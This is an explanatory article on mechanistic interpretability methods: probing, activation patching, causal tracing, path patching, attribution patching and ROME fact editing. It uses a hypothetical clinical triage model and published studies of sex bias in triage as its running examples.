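# Testing which features a model relies on with activation patching and causal tracing

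## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

Activation patching is a way to find out which of a neural network's internal states affect its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the numbers computed in one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. In causal tracing, a version of this method, the second input is a copy of the first with random noise added to the key words. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and can test explanations of a model's answers.

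A hypothetical language model labels short patient descriptions urgent or non-urgent. Given "A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for an hour", it answers "urgent". Its developer says that it relies on the symptoms and not on the patient's sex. Here, symptoms and sex are *features*, or properties of the input that the model may represent internally. Usage varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word for the internal representation itself, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses it only for representations that do not break down into simpler ones.

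The evidence people offer for sentences like the developer's often supports something weaker than the single, plain claim the sentence seems to make. Understanding why requires a rough picture of what happens inside the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and its lists are 3,584 numbers long. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the lists it receives instead of replacing them. The running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*.

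In each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions, so the position of the last word can hold information about "man" or "chest pain" from earlier in the sentence. The layer's *MLP block* (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes for a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into *logits*, one raw score for every token it could produce next. For the triage model, only the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" matter. The logit difference is the "urgent" logit minus the "non-urgent" logit, so it is above zero when the model scores "urgent" higher.

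Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream coming in and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. Because everything enters by addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token lists plus the sum of what every earlier component contributed. A researcher can therefore replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation run on from there.

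### Present, decodable, used

The word "man" is in the description, so the patient's sex is *present* in the input. It is *decodable* if someone who saw only the model's activations could tell that the patient is a man. The model *uses* it if the answer depends on that information. Only use is relevant to the developer's sentence, but decodability is by far the easiest of the three to demonstrate inside a model, which is probably why people so often substitute it for use.

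The standard way to show that a model's activations contain information about a property is to train a probe, a small classifier, on them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method formally. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an answer $\hat{y}$, computing activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The researcher freezes the model and trains a probe $g$ to predict some property $z$ from $f_l(x)$. For the triage model, $z$ would be the patient's sex and $g$ might be a logistic regression on the activations at layer 15. If $g$ does well on descriptions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about sex. Belinkov's main objection to inferring from a probe's success that the model uses this information is that the method doesn't involve the answer $\hat{y}$.

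We should expect a probe for a word to succeed when that word is in the text. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that uses only the prompt's wording and a few counts taken from it. The model in the study must choose between asking the user a question and acting. The probes predicted this choice almost perfectly, with an AUC near 1.0 (0.5 is guessing), and the baseline reached 0.93 to 0.99.

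Probes can also succeed by memorising. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word a random label, training the same probe on those labels, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. The correction can be large. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) quotes a case from Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5% on the real property and 91.9% on the random labels.

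Even if a probe passes every such check, the information it detects may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

In a similar example from triage, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous. The model's written answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. Linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, which is the chance that a probe scores a random hazardous case above a random benign one. Basu and colleagues describe this as knowledge that the model fails to act on. The probes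 do extract information that the answers mostly don't reflect, but it is less clear how much of that information concerns hazard. Of the 200 cases that a physician wrote for the study, 132 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that learned only to distinguish physician-written cases from real messages would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83.

### When decoding and causal effect come apart

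The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (October 2025), Huang and Chang compared probes with activation patching on a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count objects in simple synthetic images. A vision transformer treats small patches of the image as tokens and adds one extra token, CLS, which a final classifier uses to produce the answer. Their model had 12 layers and counted one to ten objects with 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

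In the basic experiment, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and a second image is identical except that it lacks the rectangle. The model answers "2" for the first and "1" for the second. Huang and Chang copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and recorded the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1". Separately, they trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single object token, the CLS token, or a background token.

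Copying the rectangle's activations into the run that lacked it changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. The square is identical in the two images, yet copying its middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Attention had evidently mixed information about the rest of the image into the square's position. Probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens in the middle layers, where patching the square changed the answer, but with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, where patching object tokens had no effect. Probes could also decode the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

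Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation. In the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens into CLS, so a transplanted CLS activation does not yet determine the answer. By the final layers this transfer is over, and information in the object tokens can no longer affect the answer because the classifier takes its answer from CLS.

These results come from one model trained on a toy task, with 20 image pairs. The finding that middle-layer tokens matter but are hard to decode is weaker, because a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly. The patches also carried only a rough version of the count. In one case with three objects, restoring the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The final-layer result is harder to dispute, and it matters for the triage claim because it shows that a probe can be more than 90% accurate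 on information that has no effect on the output.

Language models show a milder version of the same thing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and split the model's activations into many directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose. They then removed sets of 23 directions and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing directions that ranked high for both the probe and the model's own sensitivity flipped 10.5% of answers, averaged over five resamplings. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random ones flipped 1.0%. The directions that ranked high for the probe did affect the model's answers, but the probe's ranking was a poor guide to which directions the model used.

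### Changing the input

An obvious alternative is to leave the model's internals alone, change "man" to "woman" in the input, and see whether the label changes. The edit needs some care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a triage benchmark, swaps pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", and nouns such as "wife", and keeps every other word the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead appends one phrase, for example about insurance, to an otherwise fixed description.

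If editing the text changes the model's label, and repeated runs on the same text agree, the edit caused the change. No probe can provide this evidence. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The models rated each case on a five-level urgency scale, and between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs received different levels, depending on the model. When one of the models, Gemini-3-Flash, rated identical cases twice, 0.4% of its answers differed.

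A flip rate needs a baseline. For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the stated sex flipped 11.0% of cases, but swapping the name for another of the same sex and race flipped 9.9%. The two changes differed more clearly in the direction of the flips. Young and Matthews divided the number of flips that left the woman's version less urgent by the number that left the man's version less urgent. This ratio was 1.57 when only the sex changed and 1.02 when only the name changed. In Gemini-3-Flash, changing sex alone gave 1.00, and the bias against women (1.34) appeared only when name and sex changed together. That contrast is less secure because they ran Gemini's single edits through a different hosting service from the main test. Still, it suggests that two models can show the same bias in their outputs but produce it in different ways.

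An input test does not show how a word affects the model's output. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of headaches, blurred vision and nausea, and varied the patient's stated age and sex. At age 25, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of men and 6.7% of women to the emergency room, over 30 trials each. Wong argues that sex affects the decision through the diagnosis. On this account, the models diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull that mostly affects that group, and treat it as less urgent. The written diagnoses fit this explanation. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave that diagnosis to 86.7% of women aged 38 and sent all of them to the emergency room, so the diagnosis alone does not determine the decision. The outputs are also compatible with sex influencing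 the diagnosis and the urgency separately. Distinguishing these two explanations would require changing the model's internal representation of the diagnosis while holding the patient's sex fixed.

An unchanged label is ambiguous as well. The edit may have shifted the logit difference without changing its sign, or two internal effects of the word may have cancelled out in the cases tested. Swapping the words and counting how often the label changes is still the right test for a hospital that only wants to know whether men and women with the same complaint get the same label, on descriptions like the ones tested. The hospital needs to look inside the model when the developer makes a claim about how the model reaches its answer.

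### A claim that could turn out false

From here on, *reliance* means that, on a stated set of inputs, the output would change if the model's internal representation of the feature changed. By that definition the developer has made two claims, a positive one about symptoms and a negative one about sex, and neither is testable until someone fills in the details. One way of doing so, with figures for illustration only:

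| | Relies on symptoms | Does not rely on sex |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The main complaint | The patient's stated sex |
| Contrast | "Crushing chest pain" against "a mild sore throat" | "Man" against "woman", with pronouns to match |
| Inputs | 500 descriptions of adults with chest pain | The same 500 descriptions |
| Output measure | Logit difference, and share of labels that flip | The same |
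| Size of effect | Replacing the representation flips at least half of the labels | It flips fewer than 5%, and the average shift in logit difference, ignoring sign, is under a tenth of the shift for symptoms |

The result can depend on which inputs are tested. In Young and Matthews' main test, DeepSeek's flips went against women about twice as often as against men across all complaints, but among chest pain cases, 91 went against women and 10 against men. Young and Matthews also left 22 cases out of the pairs, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, because swapping the patient's sex in them makes no clinical sense. A developer who says "not on sex" presumably doesn't mean to include those cases, and should state that they are excluded.

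A claim that a model does not rely on a feature needs a numerical limit more than a claim that it does, because no experiment can show an effect of exactly zero. Young and Matthews set their limit, 5% of pairs, before they ran any model. A developer who picks the limit after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model meets. The limit also has to allow for how much the output changes under an edit that should not matter, such as a different first name. Otherwise, a model that is merely unstable will appear to rely on sex.

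## How does an activation patching experiment work?

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains the method with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also act on the disease, so part of the drug's total effect may pass through the aspirin.

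To isolate the aspirin's share, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from every patient while giving each of them as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin. This is the *natural indirect effect*:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

Here $Y$ is the patient's outcome, $x$ means taking the drug, $x^*$ means going without it, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would take while on the drug. An ordinary clinical trial can't measure this directly, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it. Neural networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can run the same network on both inputs and combine the results.

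*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", one of OpenAI's GPT-2 models assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The paper defines the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 93. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron (a single number in the model's activations), Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the input and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man".

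The effects were concentrated in a small share of the model's components. Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing every neuron. The neuron result is less informative than it sounds, because 57% of those neurons were in the word embedding or the layer just after it, where replacing activations is close to replacing the word itself.

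*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, resample ablation, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing as other names for the technique. "Causal tracing" causes the most confusion, because some researchers use it for any experiment that copies clean activations into a corrupted run, whether or not random noise was used to corrupt it.

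### Three runs and a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know where the triage model represents the patient's symptoms. The clean input is "A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for an hour", and the corrupted input is "A 58-year-old man has had mild throat pain for an hour". The two inputs have the same number of words so that their activations line up. A corrupted input can also be noise or an average, and the choice affects the result. The output measure is the logit difference. All the numbers in this example are invented.

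1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the chest pain description and saves its activations. The logit difference is 4.0.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on the throat pain description. The logit difference is −1.0, so the label is "non-urgent".
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the model on the throat pain description again but overwrites the output of one attention head in layer 15 with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The logit difference is now 2.5.

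The recovery score is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.7$$

In Pearl's terms, the numerator is the indirect effect through this head and the denominator is the total effect of changing the input. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Scores can also be below 0 or above 1, because some components make the model's eventual answer less likely. If the clean and corrupted outputs are close, the denominator is small and the score becomes unstable.

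Researchers usually repeat the patched run for many components and map the scores. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small, using a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the corrupted input, the second "John" becomes "Mary", and the right answer becomes "John". Nanda restored the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name mattered. Around layers 7 and 8 of 12, the effect moved to the final position.

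Parts of such a map are true by construction. Restoring the changed word at the very start must restore the answer, and so must restoring the final position at the very end, where the model computes its output. The map is informative about the route between them. Here the information about the repeated name moved directly from one position to the other, without passing through the words in between. The map doesn't show what the model does with that information. As Nanda points out, the map would look the same whether the model detected the duplicate name before the move or after it.

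A patch also can't test features that the two inputs share. Both triage descriptions are about a 58-year-old man, so patching components that represent the patient's sex makes no difference, however much the model relies on them. Testing the developer's claim about sex requires a separate pair of inputs, one with a man and one with a woman.

### Restoring and removing

The patched run above put a clean activation into a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse and put the head's corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.2. That drop is only 16% of the gap, whereas restoring the head's clean activation closed 70% of it.

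The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Restoring tests whether the head is *sufficient* to bring back the clean output when everything else is corrupted. Removing tests whether it is *necessary* when everything else is clean. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed into the answer:

| | Restoring one of them | Removing one of them |
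|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Brings the answer back | Has no effect, because the other still works |
| Both A and B are needed | Has no effect, because the other is still corrupted | Destroys the answer |

If either of two components is enough to produce the behavior, restoring them one at a time will detect both, but removing them one at a time will detect neither. If both are needed, removing will detect both and restoring will detect neither. Pearl describes a medical version of the second case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the drug's direct effect and its indirect effect through aspirin are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

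In the triage model, restoring only the head raises the logit difference by 3.5 over the corrupted run. Corrupting only the head leaves the logit difference at 3.2, which is 4.2 above the corrupted run. These two gains add up to 7.7, but the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs is only 5.0. In a purely linear network, the gains would sum to exactly 5.0, and restoring and removing the head would give the same score. Here, either the head duplicates information that other components also carry, or the output levels off once the model has enough evidence of an emergency.

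Patching results also depend on where a component sits in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Removing either word, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion. When the input is corrupted to random words, restoring only the neuron's clean value brings the completion back, because that value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. A high recovery score for a late component therefore doesn't mean that earlier ones are unimportant.

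Removal is closer to the definition of reliance because it starts from the model's ordinary run on the original input. By that standard, the triage model relies only slightly on this head. It may still rely heavily on symptoms if several heads carry information about them, which can be tested by removing those heads together.

Removing one component at a time and seeing no effect would be weak evidence for the developer's claim that the model doesn't rely on the patient's sex. Two components might each carry that information, or a backup component might take over when the usual one is removed. Researchers can cover most of these possibilities by patching in both directions and by patching groups of components as well as single ones.

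### Choosing what to measure

The results of a patching experiment can depend heavily on how the researcher measures the output. If "urgent" and "non-urgent" are the only possible answers, the probability of "urgent" is 0.98 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.92 with the head restored. Measured in probability, recovery is 0.92 instead of 0.70, so the head looks almost fully sufficient. Removing the head lowers the probability to 0.96, a loss of 3% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs instead of 16%, so the head also looks almost completely unnecessary.

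Measuring a patch's effect as a change in probability can distort it, because probabilities change little with the logit when they are near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference also roughly add up.

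When Vig and colleagues changed GPT-2 small's neurons one at a time, the effects summed to 4.0. Changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, and Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Some of this gap may come from their measure, a ratio of probabilities, because ratios multiply. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but changing them together would multiply the ratio by about 131. On a logit scale, the separate effects would sum to the combined effect. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under several other measures, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

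Probability can also mislead when there are more than two answers. Suppose the triage model can answer "urgent", "non-urgent" or "other", with logits of 1, 2 and 3, and a patch changes only the logit for "other", from 3 to 0. The probability of "urgent" rises from 0.09 to about 0.24, which could be mistaken for evidence that the patched component carries information about urgency. The logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" stays at −1.

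Wang and colleagues' results show how much the two measures can differ. Across 100,000 sentences like the one about John and Mary, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Most of the rest presumably went to words that were neither name. A patch that changed how likely the model was to produce a name could change the probability a lot while barely changing the logit difference.

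The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch merely breaks the model. In the triage example, a patch that scrambled the corrupted run until both answers had equal logits would move the difference from −1.0 to 0. The patch would get a recovery score of 0.2 despite transferring no information about chest pain. If the clean and corrupted outputs were mirror images, such as 3 and −3, the same damage would score 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately helps, because a patch that transfers information should usually raise the logit for "urgent" and not just lower the logit for "non-urgent".

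A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares all the answers at once. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the outputs before and after the patch is zero only when every probability matches. In the example with three answers, it is about 1.0 (with natural logarithms), so it detects the change that the logit difference misses. It is useful for checking whether a patched model behaves like the original overall, but less useful for testing a claim about urgency, because it also picks up irrelevant changes and doesn't show whether a patch made "urgent" more or less likely.

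Counting label flips misses partial effects. A patch that moves the logit difference from −1.0 to −0.1 closes 18% of the gap without flipping the label, while a patch that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 flips the label with a much smaller change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at several measures, and computing an extra one takes almost no compute once the run is finished.

### Following one path

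An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so we can't tell from the score of 0.7 whether the layer 15 head acts on the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate these two effects. It changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged.

The procedure takes four runs. The researcher first runs the model on the original input and on an altered one, saving the activations from both. In the third run, on the original input, the researcher gives the sender its value from the altered input, freezes every other attention head at its original value, and records the receiver's resulting value. The fourth run uses the original input again and changes only the receiver, setting it to the recorded value. Any change in the output must come from the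 sender's effect on the receiver along paths that don't pass through another attention head. These paths may include MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues let the model recompute.

Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from GPT-2 small's answer. In the altered inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They found three heads in the late layers that directly raised the correct name's logit. These heads mostly attended to that name and copied it. The researchers then made those three heads the receivers and looked for the earlier heads that determined where the three attended. They repeated this process until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

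Path patching could in principle settle whether a patient's sex affects the urgency label by way of the diagnosis, which Wong's triage results left open. A researcher would change only what the components that represent sex pass to the components that represent the diagnosis. If the label shifted about as much as it does when the patient's sex changes everywhere, Wong's explanation would be right. Pearl raises the same issue about hiring discrimination, where a court wants to know whether sex influenced the decision directly, not whether it influenced the applicant's qualifications. Before running the triage experiment, a researcher would have to locate the components that represent the diagnosis.

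Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a different input through all the others, and measures how much the output changes. If the list is complete, it shouldn't change at all. They score a list by

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unlisted paths altered}}{\text{average change with all paths altered}}$$

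The test case was induction, the ability to continue repeated text. For example, a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a passage should complete a later "N" with "athan". In the simplest account, one attention head looks at the previous word and a later head uses the result. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the later heads' effect on the predictions. Adding paths through which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same word raised this to 48.6%. The simple account was right about one mechanism but left out most of what the later heads depend on.

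A high proportion can also be misleading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a model is nearly always right and very confident, altering all the paths makes its error enormous, so even a poor list of paths scores close to 100%. The recovery score has the same problem. A corrupted input that completely wrecks the output creates a large gap, and a patch can close much of that gap without restoring anything specific to symptoms.

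### The cost of a sweep, and a shortcut

A full sweep needs one patched run for every combination of component, position and input pair. For Qwen 2.5 7B, restoring the residual stream at each of 28 layers and 20 token positions in 500 descriptions would take 280,000 runs. Patching attention heads individually takes many more. The largest GPT-2 model has 1,200 heads, so a sweep over heads and positions for a single 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Path patching needs even more runs because it works on pairs of components, and that model has 705,000 pairs of heads in different layers.

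Nanda's alternative, *attribution patching*, estimates all the patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. A backward pass is the computation that training uses to find gradients, which are the rates at which an output changes as each internal number changes. The estimate for a component with activation $a$ and output measure $M$ is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

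Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the distance the activation would move by the slope of the output at the starting point. This takes about as much compute as four ordinary runs, or about 1/30,000 of the compute needed for the patching sweep of the largest GPT-2 model.

Attribution patching gives an exact estimate only if the logit difference changes at a constant rate as the activation moves. Suppose patching the triage head moves its activation by 2 units in some direction, and the logit difference initially rises by 1.2 per unit. Attribution patching predicts a rise of 2.4. The true rise was 3.5, so the rate must have increased during the move.

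Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 small and found that they agreed well for attention heads but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Replacing a whole residual stream is a large change, and linear estimates are less accurate for large changes. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates to check with real patches. Overestimating a component's effect then does little harm, because the real patch will correct it. Underestimating an important component is worse, because researchers may never check it.

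Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two causes of such misses. The first is *saturated* attention, where a head already gives nearly all or nearly none of its attention to a word, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full patch would change the attention a lot. To fix this, they recompute the attention step exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. The second is cancellation, where a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, and a small error in either makes the total look negligible. To fix this, they randomly drop parts of the backward pass so that the effects no longer cancel.

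### When the shortcut fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from elsewhere. If $\delta$ is the distance the activation moves and $H$ describes how the slope changes along the way, the error is

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf{T}} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

A changing slope depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found that examining the patched component alone hardly helps to detect it. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them far worse, with errors above 750%.

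Their correction therefore computes the first term of the error for the whole network and adds it to the estimate. If the slope in the triage example increases by 0.5 per unit, the correction is ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1.0, which raises the estimate from 2.4 to 3.4, close to the true 3.5. For larger changes, they divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

Zhang and Wang tested this on five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary, and "facts" is the task of recalling facts.

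| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removed 82% of the error on the names task but only 8% on facts, where the remaining error was about half as large as the whole range of effects. That is surprising because, by Zhang and Wang's analysis, five steps should shrink the upper bound on the remaining error 25-fold. Perhaps the output changes too abruptly on these tasks for five steps to capture. Whatever the cause, these estimates aren't reliable for identifying which components a model uses to recall facts, with or without the correction. The single-step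 version, which takes less compute, can even make the estimates worse. In Pythia, the patch moved the activation so far that the single step overshot and doubled the error.

The correction also makes the estimate slower to compute, since it needs separate backward passes for each head. Zhang and Wang suggest applying it only where the estimate looks doubtful, which they judge by the ratio of the correction's size to the original estimate's size. They recommend checking any component with a ratio above 0.3, and the triage head's ratio is 1.0 / 2.4, or about 0.42. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

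On the names task, one GPT-2 head had the 7th largest effect when measured with real patches, but uncorrected attribution patching underestimated the effect 4.4-fold and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 in that ranking would have missed it. The head's ratio was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Misses of this kind matter most when a researcher wants to claim that a model doesn't rely on a feature. If a developer runs attribution patching on pairs of descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex and every estimate is close to zero, the model may still have a saturated head that responds to sex. Kramár and colleagues describe a check that takes much less compute than patching every component. The researcher sets aside the components with large estimates, then runs real patches on random groups of the remaining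 ones. If those patches barely change the output, she can put a statistical limit on the size of any effect that the estimates missed.

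## What did causal tracing find about how models recall facts?

Activation patching became widely known through an experiment on how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores the information it needs to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They called their method causal tracing.

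### Noise on the subject's name

Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used only facts that the model already got right. To find these, they let it continue sentence templates, kept the texts in which the right answer came before any other capitalized word, and cut each text off just before the answer. They then drew 1,000 of these prompts at random. The model gave the right next word an average probability of 27.0%.

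In the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues added normally distributed random noise to the subject tokens' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. They left the other words intact, so the input still indicated that the sentence was about a location but had lost much of the information about what was located there. They ran each prompt with ten different draws of noise, and the average probability of the right word fell to 8.47%. Much weaker noise barely lowered the probability, which left almost nothing to restore.

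The third run kept the noise but restored the clean residual stream at one layer and one token position. Each effect was a change in the probability of the right word. The total effect, averaged over noise draws and facts, was 18.6 percentage points. Dividing the average rise from restoring a state by this number gives a rough recovery score.

### An early site and a late site

Restoring states near the end of the network, at the last position in the prompt, brought the answer back. As with the sentences about John and Mary, this had to happen. The surprise was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, or about 47% of the gap. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make the rise only 6.5 points. The paper reports the same 15.0%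 for MLP blocks, where it does fit, so this may be a slip.)

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. Each point in the MLP plot therefore covers about a fifth of the network's depth and can't single out one layer. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLP blocks was centred on layer 17 and raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

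A further test supports the claim that the middle MLP blocks contribute to recall. The researchers restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. States in the lowest layers apparently affect the answer through the MLP blocks above them.

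From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame". When the researchers picked the best MLP window separately for each text, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. Picking the maximum each time inflates the first number somewhat, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the best location differs between facts. The overall pattern also appeared in larger models,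 including GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters, although the peak layers differed.

### From a location to an edit

If the middle MLP blocks store facts, changing their weights should change which facts the model recalls. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test this. An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table that maps a key representing the subject to a value representing what the model recalls about it.

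Suppose the researchers want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. They compute a key $k_*$ from the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random openings to the sentence. They then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when they insert it as the block's output. Finally, they change the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

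Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so $\hat{W}$ stores the new fact. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change to other lookups as small as possible.

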